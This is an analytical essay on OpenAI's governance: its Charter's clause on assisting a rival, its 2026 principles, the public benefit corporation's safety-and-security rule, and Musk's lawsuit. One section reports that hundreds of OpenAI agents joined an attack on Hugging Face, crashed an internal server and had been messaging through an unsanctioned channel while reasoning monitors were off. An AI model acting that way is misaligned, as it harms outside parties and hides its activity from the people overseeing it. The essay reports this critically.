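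The coalition Not For Private Gain had been fairly optimistic the previous November. In its statement on the restructuring, it listed the clause as preserved and wrote that OpenAI had "re-committed" to it. It quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition thought the clause made clear that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. It also asked OpenAI to immediately disclose any information about how it would carry out the promise.

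Ten months later, the coalition repeated its request, so OpenAI had evidently not satisfied it. This time, Not For Private Gain also wanted OpenAI to confirm in the PBC's first annual report whether it was still committed to the clause.

### The five principles of April 2026

Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, between the coalition's two assessments. None of its five principles includes a promise to stop competing or assist a rival. The closest passage is about working with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before "proceeding further with our work".

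That sentence partly resembles the clause, in that OpenAI might have to pause its work and would cooperate with competitors during the pause. But the pause would depend on unsolved problems rather than a rival's progress, and OpenAI could resume its work afterwards. Altman also wrote that OpenAI expects such periods, whereas in the Charter it had committed to act.

Digital Today's *OpenAI revamps operating principles for first time in 6 years*, drawing on Business Insider, reports 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in Altman's post setting out the new principles. Both counts are correct, and the drop in frequency is even larger because the post is more than twice as long as the Charter. The blogger caput, in *Their principles*, concludes that OpenAI has "downgraded" AGI to a footnote. This goes too far, since one of the two remaining mentions is in the mission sentence, and Altman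 also writes about "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". The counts are good evidence of a change in emphasis, but not of a new goal.

Desmarais goes further and concludes from the missing clause that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". The omission does not prove this, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* infers that OpenAI would put competitiveness ahead of AI for everyone, but the passage it cites is about something else. Altman's example there is giving up some "empowerment", or freedom for users, for more "resilience", which mostly means protection against AI's risks.

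A post on Altman's personal blog, which Desmarais quotes, is better evidence that Altman has moved away from the thinking behind the clause. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Under the clause, OpenAI would help one trustworthy project build AGI. This tension was already in the Charter, where OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

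### Whether the Charter still guides OpenAI

OpenAI says that both the Charter and its newer principles guide it. It introduces the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI wrote that five core principles guide its work and did not mention the Charter. On its *Public policy* page, OpenAI also presents the newer principles as a guide to "how we build AI".

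If the five principles had replaced the Charter, OpenAI would be at odds with the California memorandum, which treats the Charter as the statement of the principles the PBC will use. Altman would also have broken his promise to be transparent about such changes, because the post containing that promise did not say the Charter was being withdrawn. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that this part of the post reserves the right to change course, but OpenAI would still have to do so openly.

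The two documents therefore probably coexist. The Charter has more legal weight because OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general to keep it, while the five principles are more prominent in the company's public statements now. OpenAI has not explained which would prevail if they conflicted, and the clause could bring them into conflict. Altman's principle of democratization is to resist concentrating power "in the hands of the few", but carrying out the clause would combine the resources of two leading laboratories.

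The Charter still limits what OpenAI can plausibly claim about its mission, but there is much less evidence that it affects the company's decisions about competitors.

### Competing under common standards

By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were again warning about a race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly thought they could not safely slow down on their own, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Pachocki wrote that month that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

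In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different remedy from the one in the Charter. It wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It wanted limits on how far such systems exceed human intelligence, and those limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would also have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI thought the main test should be whether people can still monitor the models.

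OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

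Perplexity is easier to check than a "better-than-even chance" of AGI, which depends on a forecast. Developers can run their models on the same text and compare the scores, after adjusting for how each model divides the text into tokens. But a good score does not show that a model can work autonomously or outperform people at most jobs, so it cannot establish that a rival is close to AGI as the Charter defines it.

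| | Charter, 2018 | Principles, April 2026 | Statement, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When OpenAI would act | A suitable rival is close to AGI first | Serious problems remain unsolved | A model reaches a capability threshold |
| What it would do | Stop competing and assist the rival | Work with others before going further | Show sufficient safeguards before going further |
| Wording | "we commit" | "We expect" | "We propose" |

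If a reckless developer were in the lead, the Charter would not require OpenAI to stop competing, and the race would continue. Common standards could slow that developer too. They would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI and one rival could carry out the clause without waiting for the rest of the industry, whereas common standards are much less useful if a major developer refuses to join. OpenAI did make one commitment that does not depend on other companies, writing that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This limits what OpenAI may build but does not oblige it to help a safer rival.

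The November statement and the clause are compatible if competition is the rule and the clause is an exception for the final period before AGI. But they fit together awkwardly, because OpenAI now favours an industry in which "many companies can succeed" over a race with a "sole winner", while the clause is based on the idea that one project may get ahead and that others should help it finish.

### An abandoned promise or an overtaken one

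The evidence that OpenAI has abandoned the promise is mostly its silence. OpenAI left the clause out of its new principles without explanation, has apparently published no plan for keeping the promise, and now tells developers to keep competing. If it meant to honour such a demanding promise, it would probably have prepared to do so by the time its president thought AGI had arrived.

Another explanation is that the promise no longer suits the field. In his May 2025 letter to employees, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He was explaining the removal of the caps, but the same reasoning applies to the clause. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that many others in the industry believed several laboratories could and should win. An investor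 in both OpenAI and Anthropic was more worried about one laboratory becoming dominant.

The clause is also less useful for safety when there are several competitors. In the earlier example, the leader gained time because its only rival dropped out. If a third laboratory is also three months behind, OpenAI's withdrawal gives the leader no extra time unless OpenAI's help lets the leader finish testing sooner. OpenAI would have given up its influence over AGI without ending the race.

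This second explanation fits the evidence better. No rival has clearly met all the conditions, so OpenAI has not broken the promise, and it has kept the Charter in place. But the change in the field does not excuse OpenAI's failure to say whether it still stands by the clause. The field could also change again. OpenAI said in its 2023 statement that AGI might speed up its own development and cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". One laboratory could then pull far ahead of the others, which is the situation OpenAI wrote the clause for.

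### A weaker duty behind the same words

OpenAI made a binding change in October 2025, though the clause has kept the same wording. The attorneys general obtained an explicit reference to the Charter, but the company's directors no longer have a clear instruction to follow the clause at shareholders' expense.

The April 2026 principles only partly changed OpenAI's public commitment, because critics can still hold the company to the Charter. The November statement changed it further. OpenAI now asks every developer, including itself, to keep competing and accept the same limits, though it had once offered to stop competing for the sake of safety.

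## The mission in the 2025 public benefit corporation

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes the line beside similar claims by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest. OpenAI could not create this duty just by stating it in the Charter, but the nonprofit's directors already owed a similar one because they ran a charity for the public's benefit. OpenAI's commercial company, set up in 2019, needed a contract to impose such a duty because the managers of a business normally serve its owners.

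That contract was the operating agreement, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In May 2025, Not For Private Gain summarised this as a duty to advance the mission "above all else". That is slightly broader than the agreement, which ranks the mission only against profit. OpenAI also used the broader version, writing on its website that the agreement encoded the "primacy of the mission above all".

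The nonprofit also managed the company through an entity it wholly owned. Its directors could therefore make the company's decisions themselves, and they had to answer to the attorneys general for those decisions.

OpenAI had made a separate promise about AGI. In 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all.

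### From the first proposal to the final terms

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a PBC. OpenAI published its proposal on 27 December. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder without special powers. OpenAI did not commit to making its mission the PBC's public benefit, and Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even the nonprofit would keep that mission.

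OpenAI reversed course on 5 May 2025, saying that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the PBC would have the same mission. The coalition welcomed this but argued that control would not be enough. A director chosen by the nonprofit has the same legal duties as one chosen by investors. If those duties led the director to favour profit, the nonprofit could fire the director, but the replacement would have the same duties and might have to make the same choice. The coalition therefore wanted the certificate itself to give the mission priority.

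In October 2025, OpenAI and the attorneys general agreed that this priority would apply only to safety and security issues. Delaware approved the 30-page certificate at 8:07 a.m. on 28 October, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* by the filing agent Harvard Business Services.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
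| Rank of the mission | Above profit | At most, one interest to balance | Sole consideration on safety and security; balanced elsewhere |
| The nonprofit's role | Managed the company | Minority shareholder | Appoints the directors; can block releases on safety grounds |
| AGI, once developed | The nonprofit would govern it | No provision | No special provision |
| Who can enforce the mission | Attorneys general | Shareholders | Shareholders, and attorneys general through the nonprofit and the restructuring agreements |

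### The balance that Delaware law requires

The directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. The law does not rank these, so a director who has weighed all three can favour shareholders in one decision and the public benefit in the next.

Not For Private Gain called the obligation to the public benefit "toothless in practice". Only significant shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in May 2025, more than a decade after Delaware passed its PBC law, the coalition knew of no reported case in which any had. One of the largest shareholders in OpenAI's PBC is a charity, which is unusual. The nonprofit could presumably sue, and an attorney general could press it to do so.

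Lévesque quotes the public benefit in Anthropic's certificate as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This is about as ambitious as OpenAI's mission, but under the default rule Anthropic's directors would only have to weigh it against other interests, so a mission's wording is a poor guide to how much priority it has.

### The terms that concern the mission

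The PBC needs the nonprofit's approval to "amend any provision" of Article III, which states the mission, according to a clause quoted in the memorandum with the California Attorney General. Not For Private Gain cites the same article for the safety-and-security rule, so the approval requirement also applies to that rule.

California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice of a change to the mission, which gives him time to go to court but not a veto. The notice does not count as filed until it includes all the material facts. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

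The nonprofit's board may give up the Class N shares on which its approval right depends, though doing so would probably count as a change of control, which also requires notice. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that the PBC had not amended its certificate since the restructuring.

OpenAI's PBC must report publicly on its progress "at least annually", which Delaware does not require of other PBCs. The memorandum does not specify how OpenAI should measure progress or who should check its reports.

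The safety-and-security rule, the most important exception to the usual balancing, bars directors from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" besides the mission. The nonprofit is a stockholder, so directors may not favour a release merely because it would make the nonprofit richer.

The rule limits the reasons directors may act on, but it does not require them to choose the safest option. For example, a medical model might be able to save many lives but also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A director who honestly believed that the benefits to humanity outweighed the risk could vote to release it.

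The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is a second safeguard. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend the board's meetings and receives the same information as its members.

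Public documents do not clearly define the limits of the rule or of the committee's power. The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except to include the committee's own actions and decisions. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract with the committee or the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

### Releasing a risky model

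Suppose OpenAI expects a new model to earn $5 billion a year, but its testers see a 5% chance that criminals will use it for a serious cyberattack. Three more months of work on safeguards would cost about $1.25 billion in revenue.

The lost profit could not outweigh the mission before the restructuring, and it still cannot, because the directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' losses. Under both sets of rules, however, directors could argue that OpenAI needs the revenue for its mission, or that a less careful rival would take the lead. Commercial pressure can therefore still influence the decision if directors describe it as a concern for humanity.

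The main change is that the PBC's board now manages the company, which the nonprofit's board used to do. The nonprofit's committee can block the PBC board's decisions.

OpenAI's costly pause in training in September 2026 is evidence that safety sometimes prevails, though by then the company was also under investigation for the Hugging Face breach. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* says the pause also covered evaluation.

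### Setting prices and selling advertising

The order of duties has changed much more for ordinary business decisions. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in 2026 and expects it to raise margins, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, and advertising lets OpenAI earn money from the rest.

In a hypothetical case, advertising adds $3 billion a year to profits but makes ChatGPT's answers a little less trustworthy. Under the 2019 operating agreement, directors who thought this set back the mission could not have justified it by pointing to profit. They would have needed a reason connected to the mission, such as paying for free access or safety research. The PBC has the same mission sentence, but its directors have a different duty and may decide that the gain to shareholders is worth some harm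 to the mission.

Price cuts rarely show the difference between the two rules. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to gain market share. Lower prices also give more people access, so a director could support them under either rule. A price rise that increased profit but shut out poorer users would be a better test.

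Some decisions about advertising could still fall under the safety-and-security rule. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep mitigating risks "to teens and others", so advertisements that exploited distressed teenagers would arguably raise a safety issue.

### Lobbying

Suppose a legislature proposes compulsory outside audits of powerful models, which would cost OpenAI $200 million a year. Under the old agreement, OpenAI could not have put that cost ahead of the mission. To oppose the bill, it would have needed to believe that the audits made a good outcome from AGI less likely, for instance by diverting staff from better safety work. The PBC's directors can treat the cost itself as a reason to oppose it, unless their position on the bill is a safety and security issue.

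The bill concerns the safety of OpenAI's models, which is a good argument for applying the rule. But the committee's stated role is to oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys models, which does not obviously include politics. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying.

OpenAI's policy agenda says that its principles shape "how we engage in public policy". The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits, rules that would bind OpenAI itself.

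Executives' political donations are harder to fit into this scheme. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that Brockman and his wife cancelled a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. Brockman said people had come to see the group as opposed to safety. The couple's donations were personal, so the PBC's rules would not have governed them even if the donations had helped the company.

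| Decision | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a risky model | Mission outranks profit | Only the mission counts |
| Prices and advertising | Mission outranks profit | Directors balance the mission with other interests |
| Lobbying | Mission outranks profit | Directors balance, unless the rule covers the issue |

### How the parties judged the deal

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, California Attorney General, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice said the commitments would preserve the primacy of the nonprofit's "public safety mission" throughout OpenAI. That is fair if it refers only to safety, but the full mission no longer has primacy throughout the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer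 (2025) reported that Delaware's officials credited themselves with helping keep OpenAI true to its mission.

OpenAI said that it and the public were "better for" the changes it had made after talking to the attorneys general, according to MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025). Altman summed up the structure as "nonprofit in control", according to MLex's *Altman lays out new OpenAI corporate structure following regulatory approval* (2025).

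OpenAI says on its structure page that a PBC must "consider the broader interests of all stakeholders", so that mission and commercial success "advance together". But the order of duties matters most when the two conflict, and in those cases considering all stakeholders is a weaker commitment than a primary duty to humanity.

Not For Private Gain gave a more mixed verdict, calling the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". It considered the safety-and-security rule and the committee's approval right the most important gains. The greatest loss, in its view, was that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI as promised, although it acknowledged that OpenAI could hardly reconcile that promise with plans to sell shares to the public.

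The coalition also thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely, even though they had authority over less of its business. They could now enforce specific terms and meet regularly with OpenAI's leaders, instead of waiting for a breach of duty serious enough to bring to court.

Ebrahim was more sceptical. The Week's copy of his article, *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), lists the safety conditions under the heading "Steps that might help keep people safe". The "might" is reasonable because the conditions depend on directors being willing to use them.

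### Delays to releases

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is strong evidence that the committee exercises real authority, but the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The committee is older than the PBC, so some of the delays may have happened under the old rules.

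In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description leaves out the oversight role the attorneys general had insisted the nonprofit keep.

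OpenAI had also not updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, since April 2025. The policy therefore did not mention the committee's power to halt a release that OpenAI's thresholds would permit. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the policy.

### The people on both boards

At the restructuring, the nonprofit had eight directors, and all except Kolter also joined the PBC's board. Those seven were supposed to supervise the company as directors of the charity while balancing shareholders' interests as directors of the company. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance", but it also reduces the chance that one board will catch the other's mistakes. The yearly training required by the memorandum can teach directors about their two roles, but it may not give them an independent view.

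In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

On 9 September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. According to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, he helped develop a key method of training language models from human feedback at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

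The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the memorandum's requirement of a second nonprofit-only director, but calls it the "bare minimum" and suggests that OpenAI timed it for publicity.

The memorandum's wording leaves a small doubt about whether Christiano's appointment meets its requirement. It says that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. OpenAI had also planned for a second existing director to leave the PBC's board. But the Delaware Department of Justice described the requirement as at least two directors who do not serve on both boards, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

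Two independent directors cannot outvote nine colleagues, so Christiano may have more influence on the committee, which can stop a release, than on the full board. He has publicly asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard they can also apply to his work there.

Other shareholders also have some power over the PBC's directors. They can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the nonprofit opposed a removal with 26% of the shares, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares, or about 85% if the nonprofit's holding fell to 22%. A removal that the nonprofit opposes is therefore unlikely, and the nonprofit could choose the replacement. But the risk could grow after OpenAI sells shares to the public, which Brockman expects in 2027.

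### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the rule

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and agents had been exchanging messages through an unsanctioned channel since May. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. OpenAI's monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved.

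Not For Private Gain rated compliance with the safety-and-security rule "potentially noncompliant" but did not claim to have proved a breach. The certificate includes the rule, as the attorneys general required, but the coalition thought the incident raised doubts about whether the PBC was giving safety enough priority.

A breach would be hard to prove because the rule governs what directors consider, and employees seem to have made the known decisions. Nobody has shown that the PBC's board or the committee knew about the warning signs in June, or that either let shareholders' interests influence its response. A careless decision would not by itself show that those interests played a part.

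This does little to help OpenAI's defenders. If directors leave risky decisions to employees who do not report them, a rule about directors' motives will seldom apply. The nonprofit assigned the committee to oversee OpenAI's safety processes, and missing months of warning signs could be a failure of that oversight. The breach is therefore better evidence of weak supervision than of improper motives.

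Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC on 16 November 2026. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A year earlier, he had said the concessions he secured from OpenAI would ensure that it prioritised safety.

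His accusation sounds like a claim that OpenAI broke the rule, but the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Those laws suit his purpose better because he can argue that OpenAI misled and endangered the public without proving what its directors were thinking.

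OpenAI disputes the accusation. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, its spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical report OpenAI had published, the independent report it had commissioned, and its stronger safeguards. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". If true, this seems inconsistent with the memorandum's promise to give the attorney general's office timely information. No court has yet tested the allegations.

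### The missing yearly report

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no yearly report from the PBC, and none appears to have been published by early December. The nonprofit's tax return for 2025, as Slashdot describes it, covers the charity's finances, so it cannot replace a report on the company's progress toward the mission.

OpenAI may already be late with its first report, which was due by 28 October 2026 if "at least annually" means within 12 months of the restructuring. But the memorandum sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026, or until it has completed a full calendar year as a PBC. A short delay would matter little by itself, but without the report the public has few ways to check most of the other promises.

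Of the 20 commitments that Not For Private Gain assessed in September, it rated five plainly "compliant". It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it found no sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", one "partially compliant" and one uncertain. It left two undecided: the yearly report and the second nonprofit-only director, whom OpenAI has since appointed.

### A binding change without a new mission sentence

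The restructuring made a binding change to how the mission ranks against shareholders' interests. Directors can now compromise the mission to some extent to benefit shareholders when they make decisions about advertising, prices and probably most lobbying. Their duty to the mission on safety and security is at least as strict on paper as before, and the nonprofit must approve any amendment that would weaken it.

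OpenAI still publishes the Charter's sentence about its primary duty to humanity. That sentence remains accurate for the nonprofit's directors, and for the PBC's directors when they deal with safety and security. For the rest of the company's business, it describes a stronger duty than Delaware law or the PBC's certificate requires.

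## What the Musk lawsuit decided about the founding words

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, more than a quarter of the donations it received from 2016 to 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a federal court in California. Musk said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit, and he cited the founding documents as evidence. OpenAI replied that those documents stated a general purpose and left it free to choose a structure. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided which side was right.

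### From 26 claims to two

Musk and his company xAI originally made 26 claims against OpenAI. The table covers those that depended most directly on what the founders had said.

| Claim | Musk's argument | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Express contract | The founders made a binding agreement | Judge dismissed it early |
| Implied contract | The founders' conduct amounted to an agreement | Musk gave it up in October 2025 |
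| Fraud and constructive fraud | Altman and Brockman misled him about staying a nonprofit | Musk dropped both in April 2026 |
| Breach of charitable trust | His gifts came with conditions that OpenAI broke | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI unfairly kept the benefit of his gifts | Too late |

The dismissal of the first claim is the closest the case came to a ruling that the founding words were not a contract. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let the implied-contract claim proceed, but later made Musk choose between it and unjust enrichment. No contract claim reached the jury, although two law academics wrote in Down To Earth that jurors had ruled on breach of "a founding contract". The unjust enrichment claim did, however, rely on an alleged implied agreement.

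Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial. Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026) dates the judge's approval to 24 April. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) quotes Musk's explanation that the two remaining claims related most directly to making OpenAI keep to its charitable mission. By then he wanted any money he won to go to the nonprofit. His expert had valued his contribution at up to $109 billion.

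### The texts each side used

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces the judge's January 2026 ruling, which sets out much of the evidence. In emails before the launch, the founders agreed that a foundation would own the technology and use it to benefit the world. Musk also relied on the nonprofit's first certificate of incorporation, which had clauses on open source and private gain.

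Musk's lawyers also cited the Charter, but it can explain little of his giving. OpenAI published it in April 2018, two months after he left the board and after his quarterly donations stopped. From then on he paid only OpenAI's rent, which came to just under $10 million.

The launch post had a smaller role, mainly as evidence of what Microsoft knew about OpenAI's nonprofit mission. A Microsoft presentation from August 2016 had copied the post's phrase about financial return, and the judge cited the presentation as part of that evidence. Microsoft's knowledge mattered because Musk accused the company of helping OpenAI to breach its duties.

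OpenAI (2025) set out its defence in a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. Under the legal authority both sides relied on, a gift to a charity creates a trust only if the donor gives it for a specific purpose. A donation to a hospital could create one if it were given for cancer research, but not if it were given simply to the hospital. OpenAI argued that the only conditions Musk's lawyers could identify were those in its certificate, Charter and other public statements, and that these applied to every donation. Its tax returns and audited accounts had reported no restricted gifts, and Musk, who had access to them, had not objected.

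OpenAI supported this argument with *Oberly v. Kirby* and *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*. OpenAI's critics cite the same cases for the rule that the purposes in a charity's certificate limit how it uses its assets. OpenAI's lawyers therefore accepted that the certificate's purposes bind the nonprofit, but denied that a donor like Musk could enforce them.

But they called Altman and Brockman's 2017 assurances to Musk about remaining a nonprofit "at best, expressions of present feeling". International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports that OpenAI argued at trial that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit.

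### What the judge ruled before the trial

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found emails between the founders "highly suggestive" but thought it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. Fortune (2025) reported that she had indicated the whole case depended on that question.

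The judge returned to the charitable trust question in January 2026. Such a trust needs a donor who shows an intention to create it, some property and a charitable purpose. OpenAI said Musk had not given his money for any specific purpose. The judge replied that a condition on a gift can count as a specific purpose even if it matches what the charity already does, as when someone gives to a hospital or university "to support medical research". She applied the same reasoning to a condition that a nonprofit, open-source organisation remain one. The parties disputed whether Musk had attached such a condition, and she left that question for trial.

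This was the case's most important ruling on the founding words. It means that a sentence in a charity's certificate can also be a condition of a gift, if the donor made it one. But at that stage the judge had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so she did not find that he had done so. Her comparison with a hospital gift is also loose, because medical research is only one of the things a hospital does and naming it narrows the gift, while Musk's conditions described OpenAI as a whole.

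The judge also had to decide whether Musk could sue. He had donated through a fiscal sponsor and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose managers legally own the money once the donor has paid it in. OpenAI argued that by donating this way, Musk had given up any legal interest in what happened to the money. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, partly because the managers had passed on the money as Musk advised. She worried that the opposite rule would greatly reduce enforcement of many charitable trusts.

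### The for-profit talks of 2017

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". The judge's order lists this proposal among the events of 2017 but elsewhere dates it to February 2018. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that Musk also proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary, and that the other founders turned him down.

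On 20 September 2017 Musk told the others either to leave and do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give no more money until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director who worked for Musk.

But in his private notes from that November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning roughly a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie".

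The talks support OpenAI's claim that the founding words left its structure open. If Musk had thought the 2015 certificate already ruled out a for-profit, he would have had little reason to propose one himself or to demand a new commitment. But in his email he made staying a nonprofit a condition of further funding, and Brockman evidently understood that such a commitment could be broken. Neither document is strong evidence of what the founders meant in 2015, because both were written nearly two years later, when Musk had already given most of his donations.

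### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets outsiders offer a court their views. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. The employees had worked there at various times between 2018 and 2024, some as research or policy leads. According to The Decoder, they described the nonprofit structure as a critical condition of their involvement.

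The brief treated the Charter as a promise to the people OpenAI recruited. According to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), it argued that ending the nonprofit's control would betray employees and donors who had joined or given because of OpenAI's commitments. Central Florida Lifestyle's *Former OpenAI Employees Back Elon Musk in Legal Battle* reports that one signatory, Todor Markov, alleged that OpenAI had used the Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract talent.

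Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, saying it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before her, so it never became evidence in the case. It still has some value as evidence about OpenAI, because the signatories' time there covers six years and their account is unlikely to reflect the habits of a single team. But twelve critics are a small, self-selected group, and Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

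Even if the account is accurate, it would be hard to base a legal claim like Musk's on it. OpenAI argued in its motion that the time, skill and reputation Musk had contributed could not be property held in trust. If that is right, neither could the years of work that employees gave OpenAI because they believed in the Charter.

### The verdict of May 2026

The trial lasted three weeks. Musk told the jury that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", Newsday reported. Fortune (2026) had explained beforehand that the jury's verdict would be advisory and that Gonzalez Rogers would decide the claims herself.

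On 18 May the nine jurors reached a verdict in less than two hours. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the verdict form required them to decide first whether Musk had brought the charitable trust claim too late. If he had, they were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had breached a trust. The unjust enrichment claim worked the same way. The jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late.

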